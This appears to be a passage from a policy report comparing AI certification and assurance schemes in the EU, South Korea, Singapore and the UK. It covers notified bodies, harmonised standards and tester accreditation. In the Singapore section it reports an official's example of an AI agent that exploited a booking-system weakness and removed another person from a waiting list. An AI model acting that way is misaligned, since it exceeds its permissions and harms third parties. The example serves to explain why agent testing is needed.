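Autischer and colleagues tested the emotion recogniser in the art installation RIOT. It comes under the biometrics heading of Annex III, as do systems that identify people at a distance or sort them by sensitive traits. Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may have to be assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state.

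| | Screening program | Emotion recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The provider | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission rules covering the requirements |
| Procedure | Annex VI | Annex VII, or Annex VI if that exception applies |
| Result | The provider's declaration | Under Annex VII, a certificate valid for up to four years, and then the declaration |
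| Later checks | The provider's monitoring and any investigation by authorities | The same, plus regular audits by the notified body under Annex VII |

Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical file. It can examine the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. It can also ask for access to the trained model, but only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

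The 2026 regulation adds to the Act a list of codes that limit what each notified body may assess. The emotion recogniser would need a body designated for both emotion recognition (code AIB 0203) and systems that process images and video (AIH 0204).

A program that can reject thousands of job applicants does not need an outside assessor, though an art installation may. Lawmakers reasoned that existing certifiers knew product safety well but had little experience of the risks from most Annex III uses. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, attributes self-assessment to industry lobbying. The two accounts are compatible. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other uses later, so certifiers' inexperience need not be a permanent reason for self-assessment.

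### Presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail missing from phrases such as "appropriate accuracy". The Commission requests them, European standards organisations write them, and the Commission checks the result. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

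Providers do not have to use the standards. The screening company could design its own method for measuring bias, but it would have to persuade the authorities that the method was good enough. But the emotion recogniser's provider can avoid a notified body only by applying standards or Commission rules that cover the requirements in full. The same condition applies to some products under Annex I whose makers could otherwise assess themselves.

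In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the AI standards by 30 April 2025, a deadline they missed. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was still working when the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The review found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional decision to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and by mid-October 2026 the Commission had cited one.

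### The new dates

Lawmakers signed Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

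The European Union said it made the change because standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and different countries might have judged the same product differently. Providers of biometric systems would have had to go to notified bodies, but member states were behind in setting up the system for designating those bodies.

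The delay makes people such as job applicants wait another 16 months for these protections. It also weakens the incentive to finish the standards on time, since the drafters can include companies that would rather not face the requirements. However, the new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again.

A provider can also gain by selling early, because the Act does not apply its high-risk rules to systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the screening company makes its first sale on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new customers without a conformity assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

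### EN 18286, the first finished standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a standard for AI providers' quality management, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which is one part of the route to the CE marking.

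CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went out for public comment, turns that article into procedures. The provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to its systems and writes a strategy for meeting them. Managers set a quality policy, assign responsibilities and supply competent staff. The longest parts cover the stages of a system's life, including design, testing, data management, suppliers, later changes, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The provider must also review whether these procedures work and improve them.

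The screening company would therefore need a procedure for deciding who approves an update and what evidence that person must see. It would also need a way to get customers' complaints about unfair scores to the people who can fix the program. An annex gives optional guidance on consulting affected people about fundamental rights. For this product, those people might include job seekers and trade unions.

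The draft uses "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. If a program cuts the time employers spend reading applications by 90% but unlawfully rejects older applicants, its provider has a quality problem even if the employers are satisfied.

The European Commission assessed the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 for use under Article 17 of the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable because its aims and its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. The Commission's earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explained that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, losing a big customer over biased scores harms the company, but the Act is concerned with the applicant who loses out on a job because of those scores,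 even if the company never hears of it.

The difference is smaller in practice, because the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 also covers individuals and society. But companies set their own limits on acceptable risk, which is a poor basis for presuming that they comply with a law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the company can reuse some of its procedures, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching the two standards.

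EN 18286 does not specify how to measure bias, how accurate the screening program must be or how to test it against hidden text. Other standards are supposed to cover the product requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft open to public comment in May 2026. The drafts on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), appeared in Slovenian editions in July. EN 18286 took about nine months from public comment to adoption and another three to reach the Official Journal. At the same pace, these three would have legal effect between May and July 2027, leaving companies five to seven months to apply them.

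There are some alternatives to harmonised standards. A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as satisfying the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The Commission can also write "common specifications", its own rules with the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

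### When an updated system needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after sale that the provider did not plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The screening program could change in several ways:

- The company retrains it every month within limits described in the technical file, such as a maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women. It planned these changes, so no new assessment is necessary.
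- The company switches to another supplier's language model without having planned to, and the program becomes less accurate for older applicants. This affects compliance and requires a new assessment.
- An employer starts using the scores to decide which of its current staff to dismiss. The purpose has changed, and the employer takes over the legal duties of a provider. The original company has to give it the necessary documents, information about known failures and technical access.

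Planning changes in advance avoids a new assessment every month, but it also gives the provider a reason to describe them as broadly as possible. For the screening program, the provider also decides whether a change is substantial. If a system has a notified body's certificate, the provider must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they are substantial.

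The Act has no test for whether an updated system is still the one the assessor examined. Its definition of "substantial modification" concerns a change's effect on compliance, and small changes can add up. Suppose each monthly update reverses the program's decision on 2% of applicants, chosen at random. No single update looks important, but after 12 of them about 19% of applicants would get a different decision from the one the assessed version would have given, and overall accuracy might not have changed.

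Providers could catch this by comparing every update with the version that was assessed, not just with last month's. A standard could require this comparison and limit how many decisions may change. The draft of EN 18286 has a section on changes to AI systems, but a procedure for approving changes does not by itself define how much change is acceptable.

The rule for older systems exempts further units of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays unchanged. This suits lifts, which are built as separate units, but an online screening service may have a single copy that every customer uses, and its provider may alter it weekly. A "significant" design change ends the exemption, but the European Union does not say whether retraining on new data changes the design.

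### What compliance costs

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the Commission estimates the additional compliance cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. For the screening company, that is about €600 to €1,000 per customer if it has 40 customers, but about €6,000 to €10,000 if it has four, which could put a start-up at a disadvantage.

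An average also doesn't show how costs differ between a company's first system and later ones. A company can reuse much of its quality management system for its tenth product, whereas a firm with one product cannot spread the cost. To reduce the burden on small and medium-sized firms, the 2026 regulation allows them a simpler way to set up quality management, along with the shorter technical file. They still have to pay for good test data, which the screening company needs whatever its size.

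### Who writes the standards?

Following a harmonised standard is the easiest way to comply, so the people who draft it have considerable influence over what the law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 members of JTC 21 by searching LinkedIn and other online sources.

| Background | Members found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
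| Civil society | 13 | 9% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the committee. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients. One anonymous expert described a meeting at which people from seven countries expressed similar views and turned out to have the same line manager.

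The European Commission replied in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants", which it considered reasonable for technical documents that companies have to use. It also said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the Observatory had found at most about 70% of them. But a year later the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee.

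Neither count is conclusive. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work online, which may have inflated their share in the Observatory's search. The questionnaire's results are on a private platform, and its "independents" may include people the Observatory would class as consultants. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft text, while a charity may have one person covering several committees. However, an association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the European consumer body ANEC contributed to the standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

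The more serious worry is that such a committee may produce weak standards. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the Observatory that many participants preferred descriptions of best practice to enforceable requirements. Kris Shrishak, a researcher with long experience of standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every required step against bias and still sell a harmful system. The Commission's review offers some protection, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it is willing to refuse an established standard. The standards on bias and accuracy will be a harder test, because the committee has to choose between requiring procedures and setting measurable limits.

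In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes. The Commission answered that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and that releasing working documents would harm their commercial interests. It also objected to applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude companies that make AI.

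In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that the ruling applies to standards cited in the Official Journal, which now include EN 18286, but not to drafts. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

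In her decision of 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested several ways to do so. Her suggestions do not bind CEN and CENELEC, whose code of conduct still prohibits participants from revealing without consent who else attended a meeting.

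## South Korea's certification schemes

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers many of the uses that the EU treats as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, but it does not require certification before sale. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to both Korean and foreign companies, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Companies that want a certificate can choose among several Korean schemes, one dating from 2020.

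### Certification under the AI Basic Act

The main provision is Article 30, headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in English (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the government's role is to support organisations that carry out their own verification and certification.

The Act goes a little further for high-impact AI, its class of systems with extra duties. *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, quotes two clauses under which providers should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance" and users "should prioritise" systems that have passed. The second clause is aimed at public bodies, so private employers can ignore it. The paper cites Article 31 for the first clause, but that article deals with transparency.

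Under the Act, a provider cannot be fined just for not applying for a certificate. Fines of up to 30 million won (about €21,500 by Lee-Makiyama and colleagues' conversion) apply to companies that fail to tell users a product runs on AI, fail to appoint a required representative in Korea, or disobey an order to stop or correct a violation. Fines for breaking the EU's high-risk rules can reach €15 million, about 700 times as much.

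The government is also phasing in enforcement. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a September 2025 draft of the enforcement decree, which contains the detailed rules, mentioned a possible grace period to limit confusion and the burden on companies. In June 2026, APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys, wrote that foreign companies might need to review their AI governance during the "one-year grace period". If that year began when the Act took effect, it will end in January 2027.

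CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act, defines high-impact systems as those that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that belong to a listed area. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment, and "employment and loan assessments". The door-handle camera would not qualify because factory quality control is not on the list, although the government can add areas by decree. A company unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the government, which has 30 days to answer under the draft decree reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*.

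### Preference in public purchasing

Public bodies have to consider two separate preferences when they buy AI. One is for certified high-impact systems. The other, under Article 16(3), requires them to give AI products and services priority consideration in their purchasing generally.

Under the draft decree, a product qualifies for the second preference if an industry association confirms that it uses AI or if the science ministry adds it by public notice (law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). The government approved the revised decree on 14 July, a week before the amended Act took effect, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

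Confirming that a product uses AI is much easier than showing that the AI works. An inspection camera that missed one scratch in five would qualify as easily as one that missed one in a thousand. Shin & Kim expect the confirmation to become a core requirement in public procurement and advise suppliers to get it early. A small company that can afford only one of the two would probably get the confirmation first and leave certification for later.

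Suppose a city wants a system to help decide who qualifies for housing benefit. Two suppliers have the association's confirmation, but only one also has a certificate. Article 30 favours the certified system, but the word "prioritise" does not specify how much more the city should pay for it. If the certified system costs 30% more, the city could consider it first and still buy the other.

The South Korean government planned to raise its budget for pilot purchases of innovative products from 52.9 billion won in 2025 to 83.9 billion won (about $58 million) in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to expand public procurement of domestic AI products to support growth* (2026). The budget is not reserved for AI. The government also planned to require that at least half the components in designated innovative products come from Korea, a condition unrelated to reliability.

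### CAT: an interview service and a provincial government

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) issues the Certification of AI Trustworthiness, or CAT, and runs the scheme with the science ministry. The word 신뢰성 in the scheme's Korean name can mean "reliability", but here it has the wider sense of trustworthiness.

TTA and the ministry also published South Korea's first industry-association standard for trustworthy AI in December 2023. According to Shin & Kim's *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023), it draws on the government's 2020 ethics standards and six guidebooks for developers, and covers AI systems from planning to monitoring. TTA writes standards, helps run the scheme and decides who passes, whereas in many other schemes separate organisations do these jobs.

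Both companies and public bodies have received CAT certificates. The company Muhayu, for example, holds CAT 1.0 for its AI interview service, Monster. Monster asks job applicants questions, generates follow-up questions from their answers, and assesses what they say, their attitude and their communication skills. Employers use the results to judge whether an applicant suits the job.

Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0* reports that the review covers the company's risk management and technical governance, along with six properties of trustworthy AI. However, the article lists nine: safety, security, resilience, explainability, bias and fairness, accountability, transparency, stability, and robustness. TTA most likely pairs security with resilience, accountability with transparency, and stability with robustness, which would make six.

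Besides this list, an employer judging Monster would need to know how often the service gives the same applicant a different score on a second attempt, and whether high scorers do better in the job. Muhayu announced neither, nor did it say which version of Monster TTA had reviewed or when the certificate would expire. The "1.0" appears to be the version of the certification scheme.

The certificate is for Monster, but Muhayu's announcement also described Prism, which evaluates more than 1.2 million written applications a year. About 700 companies use one or both products. A customer could easily assume that the certificate covers Prism too.

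Monster probably counts as high-impact AI because it helps decide who gets a job. As with the screening program in the EU, the law does not require an outside assessment, but Muhayu chose to get one.

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the science ministry used its detailed rules to change whom the Act protects. The original structure protected people affected by AI, such as job applicants. Under the new rules, the duties mainly protect "users", including companies that build AI into their own services. Park warns that this makes developers responsible for protecting sophisticated customers who may have a lot of control over how the system operates. For Monster, such rules could lead an assessor to focus on what the employer needs to know and pay less attention to whether a rejected applicant can challenge a score, even though applicants have the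 most at stake and do not choose the service.

On 15 May 2026 TTA announced that it had issued the first CAT certificate in the governance category, to Gyeonggi Province for the provincial government's system for governing its use of AI. Under this system, the governor has final responsibility, a committee advises, an AI bureau coordinates the work and individual departments carry it out.

DigitalToday reports that TTA reviewed five areas: decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management. TTA took its criteria from ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations govern their use of AI. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, that standard gives an organisation's leaders guidance rather than requirements. Assessors who use it have to decide what evidence is enough to pass, and they could reasonably disagree.

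If a Gyeonggi department bought a chatbot that gave residents wrong tax advice, the province's certificate could still be valid. Separate names for the product and governance certificates would make this clearer to residents.

### TTA's certificate for manufacturing

TTA launched another certificate in August 2026, for AI in factories. It covers data collection and preparation, model development, and the installation and operation of the finished system. TTA developed it under a Ministry of SMEs and Startups project to promote the use of regional manufacturing data. *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* (홍, 2026) lists examples of the standards the certificate is based on.

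| Subject | Standards | A possible check on the door-handle camera |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024 | Whether inspectors labelled every training photograph, and labelled similar scratches the same way |
| AI quality and testing | ISO/IEC 25059 and TS 42119-2 | Whether the tests concentrate on the most serious risks and include the complete camera |
| Manufacturing systems | ISO 22400 and IEC 62264 | Whether the factory calculates its scrap rate consistently and receives the camera's results in its production software |

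The factory standards are the most unusual part. ISO 22400 defines ways to measure factory performance, and IEC 62264 deals with connections between production equipment and business software. An assessor can use them to look for faults that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, a camera that flags 99% of scratched handles in a laboratory test is useless if its signal reaches the sorting arm after the handle has gone past.

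TTA says it aims to check more than a single AI function or part of the data. This makes sense for the camera, because its performance also depends on its surroundings. A buyer still needs to know what miss rate TTA accepted and whether TTA retests the system after the factory makes changes.

### The AI+ mark

The Korean Standards Association (KSA) has issued its AI+ mark since 2020, more than five years before the AI Basic Act took effect. Software, services and electronic products that use AI can qualify. The first four holders were the IT company LG CNS, the air-conditioner maker Otek Carrier, the smart-home company Commax, and The White Communication, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pyojun Association Holds World's First AI Certification Award Ceremony*.

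*Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* (Shin, Kwak et al., 2023) describes the procedure. A company applies to KSA, which visits its premises and audits its quality management under ISO 9001 and some additional AI+ requirements. A separate company, WiseStone, tests the product and issues a test report. KSA then issues the certificate.

WiseStone runs both AI tests and software tests. The AI tests measure accuracy, precision, recall and specificity, or the average error if the system predicts a number. The software tests follow ISO/IEC 25023 and cover qualities such as speed, compatibility and ease of use. For the door-handle camera, WiseStone could count missed scratches and check whether the control screen freezes.

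AI+ combines a product test with an audit of the company, which gives a buyer more information than either would alone. For example, if the test finds that an inspection camera misses 1% of scratches, the audit can show whether the company has a procedure for keeping later versions as accurate.

Shin and colleagues compared AI+ with three foreign schemes and found little in common between their procedures or test items. They also found that most AI product schemes had no fixed list of tests, so the tester and the client agreed on what to test.

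This can be sensible, since a camera and a chatbot need different tests. But it also lets the client leave out the product's weaknesses. In the earlier example, the camera missed 0.2% of scratched handles and 4% of dented ones. Its maker could ask for a test of scratch detection alone and get an excellent result. The certificate would be accurate if it named scratch detection as the certified use, but a buyer might not notice that it didn't cover dents.

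### The industry ministry's accredited laboratories

In June 2023 South Korea's industry ministry set up the Industrial AI International Certification Forum to help Korean companies export AI products. A year later, six accredited laboratories could assess AI against international standards.

In June 2024, the forum's first certificate went to Hyundai AutoEver, the Hyundai Motor group's software company, for a system that uses cameras and AI to find surface defects. The Korea Testing Laboratory issued it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai AutoEver Awarded Korea's First Industrial AI Certification*. The system is a real counterpart to the door-handle camera, and a laboratory could test it in much the same way.

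The ministry's public announcement named the technology and the laboratory, but the newspaper's account does not give the miss rate, list of defects or lighting conditions that a test report would include. A carmaker that wanted to use the system on painted doors would have to ask Hyundai AutoEver whether the laboratory had tested it on paint.

The ministry's main argument for the forum is that exporters should not have to repeat tests. Oh Seung-cheol, the official in charge, said the ministry would work with foreign certification bodies so that a Korean certificate would be enough abroad. At that meeting, the forum grew from 17 to 23 organisations, and the members agreed to cooperate on test methods, training and designating more laboratories.

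Accreditation helps with this aim, but a foreign certifier may still have good reasons to reject the results. If its scheme requires tests on dents and the Korean laboratory tested only scratches, the exporter will need another test even if the laboratory is competent.

### How much do the schemes overlap?

The National Information Society Agency (NIA) runs another scheme, which certifies organisations that develop or use AI ethically. It began in 2024 and opened to public institutions in 2026. HuffPost Korea reported in October that the Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology had received the certification. The institute had adopted its AI ethics principles only in September, so the certification cannot reflect much experience of applying them.

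| Scheme | Organisations behind it | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | TTA and the science ministry | AI systems, or an organisation's governance of AI |
| Manufacturing certificate | TTA, through an SME ministry project | Factory AI, from data to operation |
| AI+ | KSA, with tests by WiseStone | An AI product and its maker's quality management |
| Industrial AI certificate | The industry ministry's forum and accredited laboratories | Industrial AI products, against international standards |
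| AI ethics compliance mark | NIA | An organisation's rules for ethical AI |

A Korean company that made the door-handle camera could plausibly apply for any of the first four schemes. AI+ and TTA's manufacturing certificate overlap the most, because both draw on the ISO/IEC 25000 family of quality standards and involve testing the AI. The manufacturing certificate also covers data quality and factory systems, while AI+ also includes an ISO 9001 audit. For public bodies, NIA's mark and CAT's governance category look like close substitutes.

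Shin and colleagues warned in 2023 that a growing number of schemes with different tests and standards could confuse industry. They wanted an international standard for judging the schemes, which could also lead countries to recognise each other's certificates. Four of the five authors worked at TTA, which had an interest in how the market developed and has since added to the number of schemes. Their warning is still reasonable, because a customer that receives one bid with an AI+ mark and another with CAT cannot tell from the marks which product makes fewer mistakes.

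Having several schemes also lets a company look for the easiest one. Suppose each of four schemes has a 10% chance of passing a bad camera, and their decisions are independent. A maker that applied to all four would have about a 34% chance of getting at least one certificate, and would not have to mention any refusals.

Think4BL argues that industries confuse reliability with security, safety, quality or testing, according to the Seoul AI Association's *Private Certification for “AI Reliability” Launched*. In response, the company created a private qualification for AI reliability specialists, which it sells.

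Foreign technology companies have objected more to the Act than to the certificates. CCIA (2025), an American industry group, complained that the draft decree did not separate the duties of companies that develop AI from those of companies that build it into their services. The same uncertainty affects certification, because a company whose interview service runs on another firm's language model may have to show an assessor evidence that only the model's developer has. According to Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, Korean businesses generally welcomed the Act but had hoped for more financial support.

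KSA's stated aim is to build confidence in the quality of Korean AI, the industry ministry's is to help exporters, and TTA's is for its manufacturing certificate to cover the whole life of a system. These aims could justify different certificates, but not repeating the same test. If WiseStone has already measured the camera's miss rate under suitable conditions, TTA could use that result and examine only the data and the factory systems.

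The government has tried to reduce duplicate legal duties. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), a company that meets its duties under certain other laws, such as those on digital medical products, counts as having met the corresponding duties under the AI Basic Act. This rule does not require certifiers to accept each other's tests.

Rivalry between ministries may partly explain the overlap. Park attributes the form of the AI Basic Act partly to the science ministry's wish to pass a law quickly and extend its regulation into AI. Other ministries could have similar reasons to back their own certificates, but Park's argument is about the Act, so it is only indirect evidence about the schemes.

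### Refusals and later failures

Certification bodies and their clients announce successful applications but have little reason to announce unsuccessful ones. The public accounts of CAT, AI+ and the industrial certificate name companies that passed but omit how many failed, withdrew or had to fix a fault first, and how certified products performed afterwards.

The AI+ pilot offers very little evidence of how strict the scheme is. KSA tested and audited four participating companies, and all four received the certificate. Even if the scheme normally refused one applicant in five, all four would pass about 41% of the time. The companies in the pilot may also have been unusually well prepared.

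Figures on failures after certification would be a better guide to a scheme's strictness than its refusal rate. A strict scheme may refuse few products because weak applicants stay away and others fix their products during the review. KSA could ask the owners of certified inspection systems for their miss rates after a year and compare them with WiseStone's original results. If the miss rates in the factories were much higher, KSA would know that its tests were too easy or that the systems had changed since certification.

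## Accrediting the testers in Singapore and the United Kingdom

South Korea has certified AI products since 2020, but Singapore and the United Kingdom are starting by accrediting the people and firms that test them. To certify a chatbot for factory workers, a certifier would need an agreed test and a pass mark, and for most uses of AI neither exists yet. It is easier to judge whether a testing firm knows how to look for wrong answers, employs people who understand language models and writes clear reports. A competent tester can find faults without a pass mark, just as a surveyor can find damp in a house even though no standard specifies which houses are good enough to buy.

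Singapore now accredits testing firms. The UK government is starting with individuals by helping to set up a profession whose members could later earn certificates.

### From AI Verify to accredited testers

Singapore began with AI Verify, a toolkit launched in May 2022 that companies could use on their own systems. It combines technical tests with checks on a company's procedures and produces a report for the company's managers and business partners. The toolkit checks the developer's own claims. It does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022).

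These were first-party checks. A company that wanted an outside opinion had to find a tester itself. The AI Verify Foundation argued that this was difficult because nobody had clearly defined what counts as a qualified AI testing firm, as Singapore's economic development agency reported (EDB, 2026).

The AI Verify Foundation learned how testers work from the Global AI Assurance Pilot and the sandbox that followed it. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). In one test, the firm Vulcan examined a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. In another, Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis and drug doses. These jobs require different expertise, and a tester who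 did the first well might not recognise a dangerous dose in the second.

On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme.

### What a testing firm must show

The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme itself. Singapore's national accreditation body started a separate programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2025 (Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025)).

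The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires applicants to sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, so a firm that only sells testing software does not qualify. The foundation checks the tests a firm offers against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for applications built on language models. For example, a firm that offers to test whether chatbots leak customer data must show that it can perform that test.

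The foundation also looks at a firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can do the work it claims to do. Firms must also commit to doing business in Singapore, which may help build a local industry but doesn't show that they are skilled.

The camera company could hire an accredited firm to test its chatbot. But the programme would not help the company find a tester for its scratch-detection network, because that network classifies images and does not generate anything.

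Applicants pay no fees, so the foundation does not earn more by approving more firms. But it wants to increase the supply of testers and may introduce accredited firms to customers, which gives it some reason to be lenient. Accreditation lasts 12 months. At renewal, a firm must show it is still competent, and the foundation can raise its requirements as testing methods improve.

The foundation had promised to open the programme by the third quarter of 2026, but launched it two weeks late, on 14 October. At the launch it accredited five firms: Vulcan, Resaro, PwC Singapore, Knovel Engineering and AIDX Tech. All five were among the six firms it had named in May as interested.

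Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, said accreditation recognises specific testing skills and does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). A buyer therefore needs to ask which tests a firm's accreditation covers.

This matters particularly for agents. On the day of the launch, IMDA also released a starter kit for testing them. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes and whether it stays within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Ng gave the example of an agent that was asked to book a gym class in Australia, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Only the record of the agent's actions would reveal this, and firms that are good at testing chatbots may have little practice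 in reading such records.

The foundation warns that accrediting a firm does not guarantee that the systems it tests are safe. Each test covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover later updates, differences between the tested system and the one in use, or faults that appear only when the system runs with other software.

### The UK's diagnosis

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, covers a wider range of work. "AI assurance" includes any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so it includes bias audits and reviews of a company's governance as well as technical tests.

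The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. In 2024 they contributed an estimated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the goods and services used to produce it. The government thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to using AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent assurers are a fairly small part of the market, so the £1.01 billion figure is a poor guide to how much firms spend on outside checks.

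The first problem the roadmap identifies is that customers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Some certificates for assurance skills already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The UK government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Assurers also struggle to find staff. In research with the Alan Turing Institute, the government found that auditors must be able to judge an AI system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Employers mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and had limited practical use.

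Even skilled auditors need information that their clients may not want to share, such as training data, model parameters and records of updates. An auditor who saw only the manual for the door-handle camera could not discover that some test photographs had also been used in training. Clients worry about trade secrets, and some may share more than the auditor needs, which creates security risks. A secure computing environment could let outsiders examine a system without exposing confidential material. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and OpenMined.

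The last problem is a lack of research. Assurers have little insight into how developers build the most capable systems, and investors have weak incentives to pay for new testing methods.

### People, processes or firms

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance. It left certification of AI products out of the roadmap.

| Option | What it would recognise | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
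|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and conduct | Firms could show that they employ qualified staff | No agreed list of skills and no clear training route |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers would get more consistent work from different firms | Good practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence | Firms would have a credible mark, perhaps useful abroad | Few standards to assess firms against, and very varied services |

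The UK government put professional certification first because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other two. Certifying a bias audit now could suggest that experts agree on how to do one when they do not. It could also discourage firms from improving their methods, since a changed method might need a new certificate. The government also warned about delays, citing Common Criteria, a certification system for the security of IT products, which takes an average of six months to a year.

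It also considered a regulator for the AI assurance profession premature and proposed starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. Certification could come later, perhaps beginning with auditors, whose work is better established than most AI assurance.

Certifying people first only partly avoids the lack of standards, because someone still has to decide which methods work before defining the skills an auditor needs. A certified auditor can also do a poor audit if the client refuses to provide the data. The government's plan to work out what information each kind of assurance requires may therefore improve quality as much as the certificates do.

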